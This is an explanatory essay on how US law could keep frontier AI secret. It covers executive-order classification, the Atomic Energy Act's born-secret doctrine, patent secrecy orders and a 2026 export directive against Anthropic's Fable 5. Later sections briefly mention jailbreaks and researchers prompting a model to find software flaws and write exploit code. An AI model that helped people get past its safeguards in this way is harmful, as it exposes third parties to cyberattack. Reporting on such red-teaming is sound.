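# State Classification of Frontier AI and the Born-Secret Doctrine

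## How official secrecy works and what could be hidden in AI

A government classifies information by marking it secret and limiting who may see it. In the United States, classification covers military plans, codes and intelligence sources, and it could also cover artificial intelligence. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the research and computing behind them. Private companies currently build most of it, and they announce their models to attract customers. A state project would not have that motive, so outsiders might not know if it had the most capable AI in the world.

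How much of an AI project a state could hide depends partly on secrecy law and partly on the project's physical form, since some pieces fit on a disk and others fill a warehouse.

### Ordinary classification

The current American rules for ordinary government secrets date from December 2009, when President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set up a single system for classifying, protecting and releasing national security information. The order has survived three changes of president. Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives, still treated it as the governing text in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), published in August. But Obama revoked the previous order when he signed his, and a successor could rewrite most of the conditions below without a vote in Congress. Not all of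 the framework is so easy to change, since the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists public laws and administrative directives alongside executive orders as sources of the rules.

An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", the power to decide in the first instance that information is secret. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage. AI fits easily into these categories, since one covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and another covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and projects.

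The president, the vice president and the heads of certain agencies hold original classification authority, along with officials to whom they delegate it in writing. In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force said there were hundreds of such officials and conceded that overclassification was frequent, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Many more people apply the markings, because anyone who extracts or summarizes classified material, or follows a classification guide, carries the original decision into new documents without needing that authority. If one line in a guide classified a certain model's test scores as Secret, it would cover every spreadsheet and slide in which the model's engineers later included those scores.

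The three levels differ only in the harm that the official expects from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To read classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that he or she is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. Need to know is the most restrictive requirement, because someone in the executive branch must decide that this person requires this information for a lawful government task. Even a Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle its holder to browse classified material. A few senior officials can restrict access further by creating a special access program.

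Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the strict need-to-know rule to civilians, though it is often attributed to the generals of the Second World War. The science administrators who ran American weapons research from 1940 compartmentalized their own staff's work, partly to convince the Army and Navy that academics could keep a secret. General Groves then enforced the rule throughout the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. This caused a significant delay in at least one instance.

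Obama's order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, and they should not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to. But nobody can sue to enforce these limits, because the order by its own terms creates no enforceable rights.

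The remaining remedies are administrative and slow. People who already have access may challenge a classification, and members of the public may ask for a review of a particular document, with appeals ending at an interagency panel. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting before the panel in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. A request must also describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard for an unannounced project. If the existence of the records is classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny it. Classification does expire on a date or event that the classifying official sets at the outset, by default within ten years and in most cases within twenty-five, but even ten years would span several generations of AI systems.

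The condition that matters most here is government ownership, production or control. A company that trains a model with its own money and no government involvement holds nothing that an official could classify under the order, however dangerous the model is. A contract changes this because the company then produces information for the government. A contractor who creates something that seems to need classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Obama's order defines some four dozen terms but not "control", so it is unclear whether a company that lends its model to a government laboratory for testing has put anything under government control beyond the laboratory's own results.

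Nuclear-weapons information is born secret. The Atomic Energy Act makes it Restricted Data from the moment anyone creates it, without an official having to decide to classify it. The government does not have to own the information either. Quist points out that a physicist working alone could therefore produce a document that she has no clearance to keep.

### What there is to hide

A government might want to protect five parts of frontier AI work: the model weights, the training methods, the computing sites, the test results, and the project's own use of its systems. They differ a good deal in how easily a thief could copy them and how much of them an outsider could see.

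Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up an AI model. They are stored as a very large computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without repeating the research or spending that produced it. Outsiders can learn something about the weights only if the owner lets people use the model or if a copy leaks.

Training methods are harder to pin down. They include the choice of data, the design of the model and many small discoveries about what works, and they exist in code, notes and people's heads. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) call them algorithmic secrets and treat protecting them as a separate problem from protecting weights. This is sensible, because securing a file server doesn't stop someone from recording a conversation. In October 2026 the FBI arrested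 an OpenAI employee for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room where, according to the complaint, people discussed proprietary research, product plans and dealings with government (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). The charge is unproven, but a recorder in such a room might capture valuable research without any access to the weights.

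A method can also be important even if it takes very little information to describe. In 1940 American physicists held back a paper showing that graphite would slow neutrons well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the rest of the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. An insight about how to train a model could be just as short, and a person who understood it could take it out of the building without any documents or files.

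Data centers are hard to conceal and, unlike software, can't be copied by stealing a file. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which is why Barnett and Scher judge that outsiders can probably see a good deal of AI development today. They add that this could change, for example if developers came to need less hardware. Outsiders also can't tell what a data center is doing by looking at the building, because it looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

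Test results fill a few pages and record what a model can do, such as how often it breaks into a practice network or solves a chemistry problem. When a company sells access to a model, outsiders can compare the company's results with their own, at least for the version it sells. Outsiders cannot test a model that never leaves a state laboratory, so the laboratory's results are the only ones available.

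Internal use of a model leaves the least evidence for outsiders to find. A project might use its model to write code, plan operations, search intercepted messages or design the next model, and the direct record would be logs on the project's own machines. Outsiders would see only the effects, such as a foreign network failing or a weapon arriving two years early, and it may not be obvious that AI was involved.

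Officials can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts. Obama allowed this when the facts together reveal something that no single one does. An agency could release the address of a site, a power contract and a list of job openings, and still classify its own document that combines them. The rule applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not by itself stop a reporter from combining the same facts.

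### The four facts

An outsider who wants to understand a secret AI project needs to learn four facts about it.

- Existence: whether there is a project at all. An example would be that an intelligence agency is training a model of its own.
- Scale: how much money, staff and computing it has. It makes a difference whether the agency uses a hundred thousand advanced chips or one thousand.
- Capability: what its systems can do. The world knows that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, far outpaced people at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) recounts. A government that had built the same model could have kept that to itself.
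- Use: what people do with the systems. In an October 2026 memo Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of War, ordered a pilot of AI tools to help the Pentagon classify and declassify documents, according to ExecutiveGov. That is a use the public knows about.

A government can hide any of the four while disclosing others, and classification procedures make this easy. Under Obama's order, agencies mark documents portion by portion, and when only a small part is secret, they are supposed to move it into a classified addendum whenever practicable. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is similarly divided. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, describes six public pages ordering the military to become "AI-first" and a classified annex distributed separately. The public knows that the strategy exists, but only cleared readers know what, if anything,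 the annex adds about scale or use.

Other cases from 2026 draw the line between public and secret facts differently. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks. ExecutiveGov could report the deals and name companies, but the tasks the systems perform on those networks can remain classified. In June President Trump ordered agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A model may therefore be on sale while the government's measurement of its ability to attack computers stays secret. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to such models. By August the White House had announced that the framework was finished,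 but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start to use them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

So an official acknowledgment may be of little value. If a government admits that it has an AI project, a legislator or a journalist knows whom to ask, which is a real gain, but the project could still have almost any level of capability and almost any use. Conversely, an observer might see the scale of a site before learning that it belongs to a state project, or might suspect a capability from an attack that nobody has traced to its source. Wartime officials understood how much a name could reveal. They dropped the word "uranium" from the title of the committee that oversaw the early atomic work and, Quist records, called it Section S-1, so people could know that the section existed without knowing its purpose.

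Secrecy about AI could matter more than secrecy about an ordinary technology because, Barnett and Scher argue, progress in AI could give one country a decisive military advantage. Their claim is conditional, and they favor an international halt to frontier development, so they have reasons to take the possibility seriously. But secrecy matters even if such an advantage is not very likely. A government that can see a rival's lead can bargain over it or try to match it, while one that only suspects a lead has to guess. If it guesses too high, it may sabotage the rival's project, and if it guesses too low, it may find out too late to respond. Barnett and Scher also argue that if countries deter each other by threatening sabotage, the arrangement is stable only while each can see what the others are building. Secrecy also affects the balance of power at home, between those who command a project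 and everyone who is supposed to check them. Foreign rivals might even learn about a project before some senior officials at home do. Few people even at the top of the American government knew the purpose of the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima, and by early 1946 there was news of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada.

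## How the Atomic Energy Act makes information secret from creation

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved the American atomic program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and put nearly all atomic information into a new legal category, Restricted Data. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 and has often amended the replacement, but the category survives. The current Act still refers to "the Commission", although Congress broke it up in 1974 and the Department of Energy now controls the information.

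### What counts as Restricted Data

Restricted Data means all data on three subjects, except what the government has formally removed from the category. Because the definition covers "all data", it applies no matter who produced the data or where. The Department of Energy's rules define information as facts, data or knowledge rather than the paper or disk that holds them, so even an unwritten idea could qualify. The department's *Restricted Data* lists the three subjects, each of which is broader than it looks.

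- The "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (as amended to 2024), defined an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. A missile that carries the device doesn't count if the two can be separated. "Design" covers blueprints and specifications, and also the research and development data behind them, so an engineer's calculations count as well as the drawing that came out of them.
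- The "production of special nuclear material". This is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Commission may add other materials by its own determination, in which case the secret category grows without a new vote in Congress.
- The "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy". Read literally, this takes in every civilian power reactor, which is why so much of the history of Restricted Data concerns letting information out.

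The definition applies whether or not disclosure would do any harm. Harm matters only when someone considers releasing the data. Quist notes that, in theory, officials make subjective judgments about Restricted Data only when they declassify it, whereas under an executive order they make such judgments both when classifying information and when declassifying it.

Restricted Data also includes information about other countries' work. Congress provided for removing information about foreign atomic programs from the category, which implies that such information starts out as Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Commission took this view in a guidebook from about 1973.

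### From the 1946 Act to the 1954 Act

Congress nearly passed a looser law. Senator McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only the related technical information. But one witness told the Senate committee that science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and the senators failed to find a workable line between them. They also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and news of Soviet spying reinforced that doubt. Congress ultimately treated atomic weapons, power and science as largely inseparable, and controlled all three.

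Atomic scientists had already helped to defeat an earlier bill drafted by War Department lawyers. The scientists objected to military control and to the bill's severe security provisions, according to Quist, who draws on the history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. They won on military control, but the law that Congress passed in August 1946 was still strict on secrecy. The Commission could release only what it determined could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Read literally, that test ruled out publishing anything that would harm security even slightly, however useful it might be.

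This became awkward once companies wanted to build power reactors. Private firms could generally see Restricted Data only if they needed it for defense work, although the Commission began letting some study teams see it in 1951. President Eisenhower also wanted to share reactor technology with friendly countries under the Atoms for Peace initiative he announced in December 1953.

The 1954 Act slightly widened the definition of Restricted Data and made declassification much easier. Congress added the "design" of weapons to their manufacture and utilization. It also replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", mainly to cover fusion fuel such as tritium, and changed the production of "power" to the production of "energy". The new test for declassification was whether the Commission could publish the data "without undue risk to the common defense and security", so an official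 could now accept some risk if it wasn't excessive. Congress also told the Commission to review Restricted Data continuously for information it could release, and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading atomic knowledge.

The 1954 Act had no express provision for giving companies access to Restricted Data for commercial purposes, so in April 1955 the Commission used its administrative powers to create an Access Permit Program. Under the program, a company could use Restricted Data for civilian applications in its own business. The Commission also offered a limited "L" clearance, instead of the full "Q" clearance, to people who needed only Confidential atomic information.

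### What happens to a new idea

Suppose a chemist at a private company, without a government contract or permit, works out how to make gas centrifuges enrich uranium more cheaply. Her idea concerns how to produce special nuclear material, so it fits the definition. On the born-secret reading, it is Restricted Data as soon as she has it, even if no official knows about her work. According to Quist, the rationale is that a new discovery might be so significant for national security that it needs absolute control immediately.

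Under the Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification reviews it. The director starts from a list of subjects that are generally secret, such as detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material, and a list of subjects that are generally open, including basic science and general descriptions of how production processes work.

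The director then weighs seven criteria. Some concern how much the information would help a foreign weapons program or terrorists, and others how much publishing it would benefit public discussion and economic growth. One is whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would "cast doubt on the credibility of classification programs". The director may not classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. If the director classifies it, it gets one of the same three levels as other secrets.

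The U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare* bars the department from letting anyone see Restricted Data until investigators have reported on the person's character, associations and loyalty, and the department has found that access won't endanger the common defense and security. Contractors and licensees must promise in writing to apply the same rule to their staff. Our chemist has made no such promise, and Congress didn't direct this provision at people like her, but like Quist's lone physicist, she might not be allowed to keep her own notes.

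The Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data, so a person commits no offense by having an idea that qualifies. She can commit one by disclosing it, and the penalty depends heavily on her state of mind. Under the U.S. Code, she can go to prison for life if she discloses the data with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. If she only has "reason to believe" that someone will use it for either purpose, the maximum is ten years in prison or a fine of $50,000. A person who acquires Restricted Data with hostile intent also risks a life sentence.

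Insiders have an additional duty. Current and former government employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees break the law if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, even for a good reason. The U.S. Code requires only that they had reason to believe that the data was restricted and that the recipient was unauthorized. The penalty is only a fine of up to $12,500, with no prison term. An outsider who conspires to receive the data can incur the same fine.

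These provisions don't fit the chemist well. She isn't an insider, and if she publishes her method because she thinks it will make electricity cheaper, she has no hostile intent. A prosecutor relying on the ten-year offense would have to prove that she had reason to believe the data would be used against the United States or to another country's advantage. That might not be hard to prove for a centrifuge improvement published in an international journal, but it would be much harder for an obscure result whose military value only a weapons designer could recognize.

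The government can also try to prevent publication. If the Department of Energy judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to, the U.S. Code allows the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction. This power applies to "any person", including people without a contract or a clearance. By Quist's count, the government has gone to court over Restricted Data only once against a private party who refused to comply, in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned an article on the hydrogen bomb.

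Restricted Data stays in that category until officials decide to remove it. It doesn't automatically become public after a set time, and a leak doesn't declassify it. If a disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, the Department of Energy will consider declassifying the information. Until the information is declassified, people with access may not confirm that it is accurate or even that it is classified. A cleared scientist therefore could not tell an outsider that a weapons calculation she had found in a library was correct.

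The Energy and Defense Departments jointly decide whether to allow publication of data that mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, and the president settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this data remains classified, but military personnel can handle it with their ordinary clearances.

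### Why officials can't simply take information back

In 1954 Congress provided that the Commission "shall have no power to control or restrict the dissemination of information" except where the law grants that power, and the provision remains in the U.S. Code. The government read this to mean that it could not reclassify Restricted Data after declassifying it, because it had already found that publication was safe. Executive orders, by contrast, have allowed officials to reclassify some information after releasing it.

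The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors declassified a great deal of information between 1955 and 1978, partly to help the nuclear power industry. Officials later regretted releasing some of it, because it gave other countries more help toward a bomb than they had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress responded by letting the Energy Department restrict certain unclassified information, including declassified weapon-design information. The department must first determine that spreading the information could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage.

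The government can partly restore Restricted Data controls in two other ways. Under the U.S. Code, the Energy and Defense Departments can return weapon-design information from Formerly Restricted Data to Restricted Data if they agree that it needs the stricter protection. That information was already classified, so the public loses no access. The second way affects researchers more. Since 1998 the Energy Department has claimed the power to treat new information as Restricted Data even when it has declassified the subject, unless the information is already widely available. A chemist who relied on an old declassification might therefore find that the next result in the same line of work was secret.

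### When private researchers created the information

For years after the war, the question of private research was largely theoretical because the government ran the facilities where most atomic information originated. There were exceptions, but the private party usually gave way. In March 1950, for example, the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

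In the mid-to-late 1960s, the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four did. The companies had done the research under permits that gave them access to Restricted Data, so this was not purely a case of outsiders discovering a secret on their own. Still, the government was able to end a line of private research without buying the companies or taking them to court.

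The best-known later case is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a method of enriching uranium with lasers. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. Quist describes this as the first classification of privately generated Restricted Data under the department's 1998 regulation. That is narrower than the claim, often made about SILEX, that the government had never before treated private research this way. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, officials had already faced the question of how to control Restricted Data from a private company that was studying controlled fusion. The company was almost certainly KMS Industries of Michigan, which was trying to produce fusion with lasers.

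SILEX also belongs to a field with an exception to the born-secret rule. Under department procedures from 1967 and 1972, researchers may work openly on new ways of separating isotopes, other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, until a method shows "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material. Quist remarks that such information is classified only when it reaches "adolescence". This is a sensible way to treat speculative research, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle that the information was secret from the start. It also puts a company at risk, because the restrictions take effect just as its method begins to look valuable.

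A more doubtful example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a plutonium bomb on paper in 1976 from unclassified sources. Accounts differ over whether officials then seized or classified his work. If Quist is right that *The Progressive* was the only lawsuit over Restricted Data, the government can't have fought Phillips in court over it. Officials also can't have made a formal determination like the one for SILEX, because the regulation requiring it came two decades later. An informal request, or a professor's decision to keep the paper out of circulation, would be consistent with both facts. Designing the bomb was not itself an offense under the Act, but using public sources did not guarantee that the design fell outside it, because "all data" includes new combinations of old facts.

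### Whether Congress intended the rule

Neither Act contains the phrase "born classified". Congress didn't explicitly describe Restricted Data as classified either, and Quist has to infer its classified status from the provisions for declassifying it. So officials supplied at least some of the doctrine themselves.

The wording of the Atomic Energy Acts gives considerable support to the view that information can be secret from creation. Congress restricted "all data" on the subjects it listed, without specifying who had to own the data, and allowed only the Commission to lift the restriction. McMahon's first draft was narrower, but Congress abandoned it. The Acts also mention only declassifying data and removing it from the restricted category. If data on bomb design were unrestricted until an official classified it, Congress would probably have assigned someone to classify it.

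It is less clear that Congress had the lone inventor in mind. In 1946 the government owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country and controlled the work from uranium mining to finished weapons, so a rule making atomic information secret from creation would have seemed to describe existing practice. The clearance provisions also concern the Commission and the firms that deal with it, and the heaviest penalties require hostile intent. That would be a strange way to write a general ban on private scientists discussing their own ideas. Congress probably meant the category to be automatic and left officials to work out how this applied to outsiders once private nuclear research grew.

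Donald Woodbridge, a classification officer for an Energy Department contractor, said the phrase "born classified" gives "the professional classificationist unanswerable authority".

### How the Energy Department treats private work

The department has since made that authority harder to use. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations as of July 2026, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy could classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They had to do so in writing and could not delegate the decision. The department then had to announce the determination in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice did not have to reveal any details, and it had to protect both the private party's interests and national security.

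The legal effect of the secretary's signature is unclear. If the information was Restricted Data from creation, the signature only recognizes its existing status, and the chemist was at risk from the start. If the signature makes the information secret, private work isn't born secret. Quist's account of the statute supports the first reading, because he thinks officials can only recognize Restricted Data or declassify it. The rules are muddled on this point because they contain both a presumption that new information is restricted and a provision that the department "may classify" private work. In practice, a private researcher is probably fairly safe until the secretary acts, unless she sends her results to a foreign government, but she can't be certain.

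Quist sees a similar problem with the rule, borrowed from ordinary classification, that officials should not classify information when they have significant doubt. He questions whether the Act permits this rule for Restricted Data, since the definition applies whether or not officials have doubts. Officials have in effect added a test of harm for classifying information, when Congress required one only for declassifying it. This makes the system more reasonable, but a less cautious department could remove the test by changing its regulations.

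The Energy Department has criticized the system too. Reviewers in its Fundamental Classification Policy Review, which began in 1995, objected to the controls on unclassified information that Congress had added in 1981. They wanted to limit these controls to information about the physical security of nuclear sites and materials, and argued that scientific information that must be withheld for national security "should remain classified". They therefore wanted clearer categories, but not necessarily less secrecy. They also asked for an amendment to let officials reclassify declassified atomic information in some circumstances, which would have weakened one of the few firm protections the Act gives people outside the government.

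Restricted Data and ordinary national security information can carry the same markings, but they follow different rules on nearly every point that would matter to a private researcher.

| | Restricted Data | National security information |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rule comes from | An Act of Congress | A president's executive order |
| Who decides that it is secret | Nobody has to at creation; the Energy Department reviews it later, and private work needs a written determination by the secretary or deputy secretary | An official with original classification authority |
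| Whose information it can be | Anyone's, including a private person's | Only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it |
| How the secrecy ends | By a formal decision that publication poses no undue risk; there is no expiry date | On a date or event that the classifying official sets, or by an earlier decision |
| Who may declassify it | The Energy Department, jointly with the Defense Department for data on military use; the president settles disagreements | Normally the agency that classified it; an interagency panel hears appeals |
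| Who may read it | People with a suitable clearance after an investigation, and a need to know | People with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know |

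## Existing powers to restrict or classify AI work

No American law makes AI research secret from creation, so an official who wants to restrict it must use a power that Congress or a president created for another purpose. The five plausible options are the Atomic Energy Act, ordinary classification, secrecy orders on patent applications, export controls, and the Defense Production Act. All five can affect an AI company, but only some would require it to keep quiet.

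### Nuclear secrets inside an AI model

The Atomic Energy Act could apply to AI if a model produced information about nuclear weapons. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson compare such a model to Howard Morland, whose hydrogen-bomb article *The Progressive* planned to publish in 1979. Morland worked from interviews and public sources. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but objected to his explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. A model trained on the same public sources might combine them in the same way. Zhang and Henderson conclude that its instructions for building a bomb could be Restricted Data, and that there is a "high chance" of liability for communicating them.

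Zhang and Henderson are probably right that the instructions could be Restricted Data, given the Act's broad definition. Liability is less certain. The 1979 preliminary injunction came from a trial judge and binds no other court, and a prosecutor would still have to prove the developer's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson reply that once the judge accepted that the article could injure the United States, he more or less assumed the publisher had reason to believe it would. AI companies have also publicly warned of nuclear risks from their own models, as Anthropic did in October 2024, and a prosecutor could quote those warnings.

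A company can expect its models to become dangerous without knowing that a particular answer contains Restricted Data. Most AI developers couldn't tell, since they have no clearance and cleared scientists aren't allowed to confirm it. It would also be perverse if publishing a warning increased a company's legal risk. An injunction seems more plausible than a conviction, because the government can seek one before anyone has disclosed anything.

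Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, might be born secret if people could retrieve nuclear information from it. The weights, or at least the ones that hold the information, would then be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded it. They think that perhaps only the outputs would be born secret if the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's answers.

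This distinction doesn't fit the doctrine very well. A bomb design in a locked safe is as restricted as one in a magazine, so if training has put Restricted Data into the weights, a filter leaves it there, still restricted. The filter only affects whether the developer communicates the data, which is what the main penalties concern. Filters also fail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspected no developer could yet make a model that perfectly resists jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. On a strict reading, a company could hold Restricted Data in its main product even if none of its engineers were cleared to see it. Officials would probably be reluctant to adopt that reading, since it might commit them to taking a commercial model from its owner.

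A model might also work out a weapon design that isn't stored in its weights. A physicist who could design a bomb is not Restricted Data, and by the same reasoning the model shouldn't be either, although whatever it wrote down could be. Zhang and Henderson leave open when an AI system that does its own research would count as Restricted Data.

The Atomic Energy Act does not make AI research itself secret. A new training method would not be Restricted Data, because it does not reveal how to design a nuclear weapon, produce special nuclear material or generate nuclear energy. That remains true even if a weapons laboratory later trains a model with it, although the laboratory's warhead simulations would be Restricted Data. The Act also does not cover a model that could break into banks or help someone make a pathogen, unless the model also reveals nuclear information of this kind.

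If the Energy Department followed its own rules, it couldn't classify nuclear information from a private model in complete secrecy, because it would have to announce the determination in the *Federal Register*. An inquiry before the announcement could be much quieter. Zhang and Henderson note that the secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's outputs, and that private conversations with officials might be enough for a handful of large companies.

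### Work done for the government

An AI company usually becomes subject to ordinary classification through a government contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how far one commercial developer, Anthropic, went into classified work. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then the military was already using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic dedicates to national security customers.

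Under the government's rules for cleared contractors, officials can generally classify work a company did outside a classified contract only if it incorporates classified information the company received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A company could incorporate classified information by accident. For example, a classified Pentagon test might find that a model fails in a particular way, and the company's engineers might change the model's training to correct the failure. If the fix reveals the finding, officials would have grounds to classify the fix, even if it also improves the version sold to the public.

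Contract terms can restrict information that isn't classified. Each classified Pentagon contract comes with a specification of what the contractor must protect. For sensitive work, the Pentagon also uses a standard clause that forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract without an official's approval, unless the information is already public or comes from fundamental research. A company that accepted this clause could breach its contract by announcing how many chips it had set aside for the job. It would risk losing the contract, whereas disclosing classified information can be a crime.

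A company can also supply a model under contract without knowing how the government uses it. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. But the court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing the ban and no direct view of how the military used the model. Even a candid supplier might therefore know only that a project exists and roughly what its model can do.

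Officials can classify the guide that lists the secrets, and sometimes the contract's existence, so ordinary classification is the easiest of the five powers to use without outsiders noticing.

Obama's order exempts basic research with no clear link to national security. The exemption would probably cover a mathematical result about why neural networks learn, but it might not cover a method for training a frontier model more cheaply. Such a method is closer to engineering, and an official could argue that anything that helps a rival government build frontier models is clearly related to national security. University researchers have some further protection from a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985, which told agencies to leave federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to decide before awarding a grant whether the work needed to be classified. A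 laboratory should therefore get some warning and can turn down the grant.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives officials power over private research, including non-nuclear research, when someone files for a patent. The Patent and Trademark Office shows defense agencies any application whose disclosure might harm national security. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The government does not need to own the invention or have paid for it.

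An order lasts for up to a year, but the office can keep renewing it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors may appeal an order to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for the damage it causes. They generally can't avoid the system by filing abroad first, because they need a license to do so until six months after filing in the United States.

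The public can learn how many orders there are, but not what most of them cover. About 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. The office has typically imposed roughly a hundred new ones a year, so most of the total must be old orders that it keeps renewing. It separately counts "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors without government backing. These have usually been a minority of new orders, so most new orders fall on inventions that the government owned or sponsored, many of which it could have classified anyway. The totals don't show whether any of the inventions concern AI.

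Secrecy orders cannot reach an inventor who never files a patent application. AI companies often have good reason not to file, since a patent would publish the method and it would be hard to prove that a rival had used it in secret. If officials regularly imposed secrecy orders on AI methods, companies would have one more reason to rely on trade secrets instead.

### Export controls and the Fable 5 directive

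Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the United States, the department treats this as a "deemed export" to her home country.

On June 12, 2026, the department used this power on two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg saw his letter and quoted from it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published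 in The Straits Times. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown lawyers examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The department's own export regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in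 countries such as China and Russia.

The lawyers considered this use of the powers novel in several respects. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights but not models as such. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and Lutnick did not say what. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not. He relied on a provision about military intelligence services in certain countries to restrict every foreigner, including people in allied countries with no military ties.

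Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers see this as a sign that the department lacks that power now. This is plausible but not conclusive, since legislators also write bills to remove doubt about existing powers. The lawyers do accept that the government's worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities.

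Anthropic was free to discuss the order, and the same day it disclosed when the letter arrived, whom it covered and which models it affected. It could not fully explain the order, because Lutnick had given no specific reasons and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by the end of the month, traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says many less capable models could do the same. If so, the order looks disproportionate, though the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion and the Commerce Department declined to comment on the letter.

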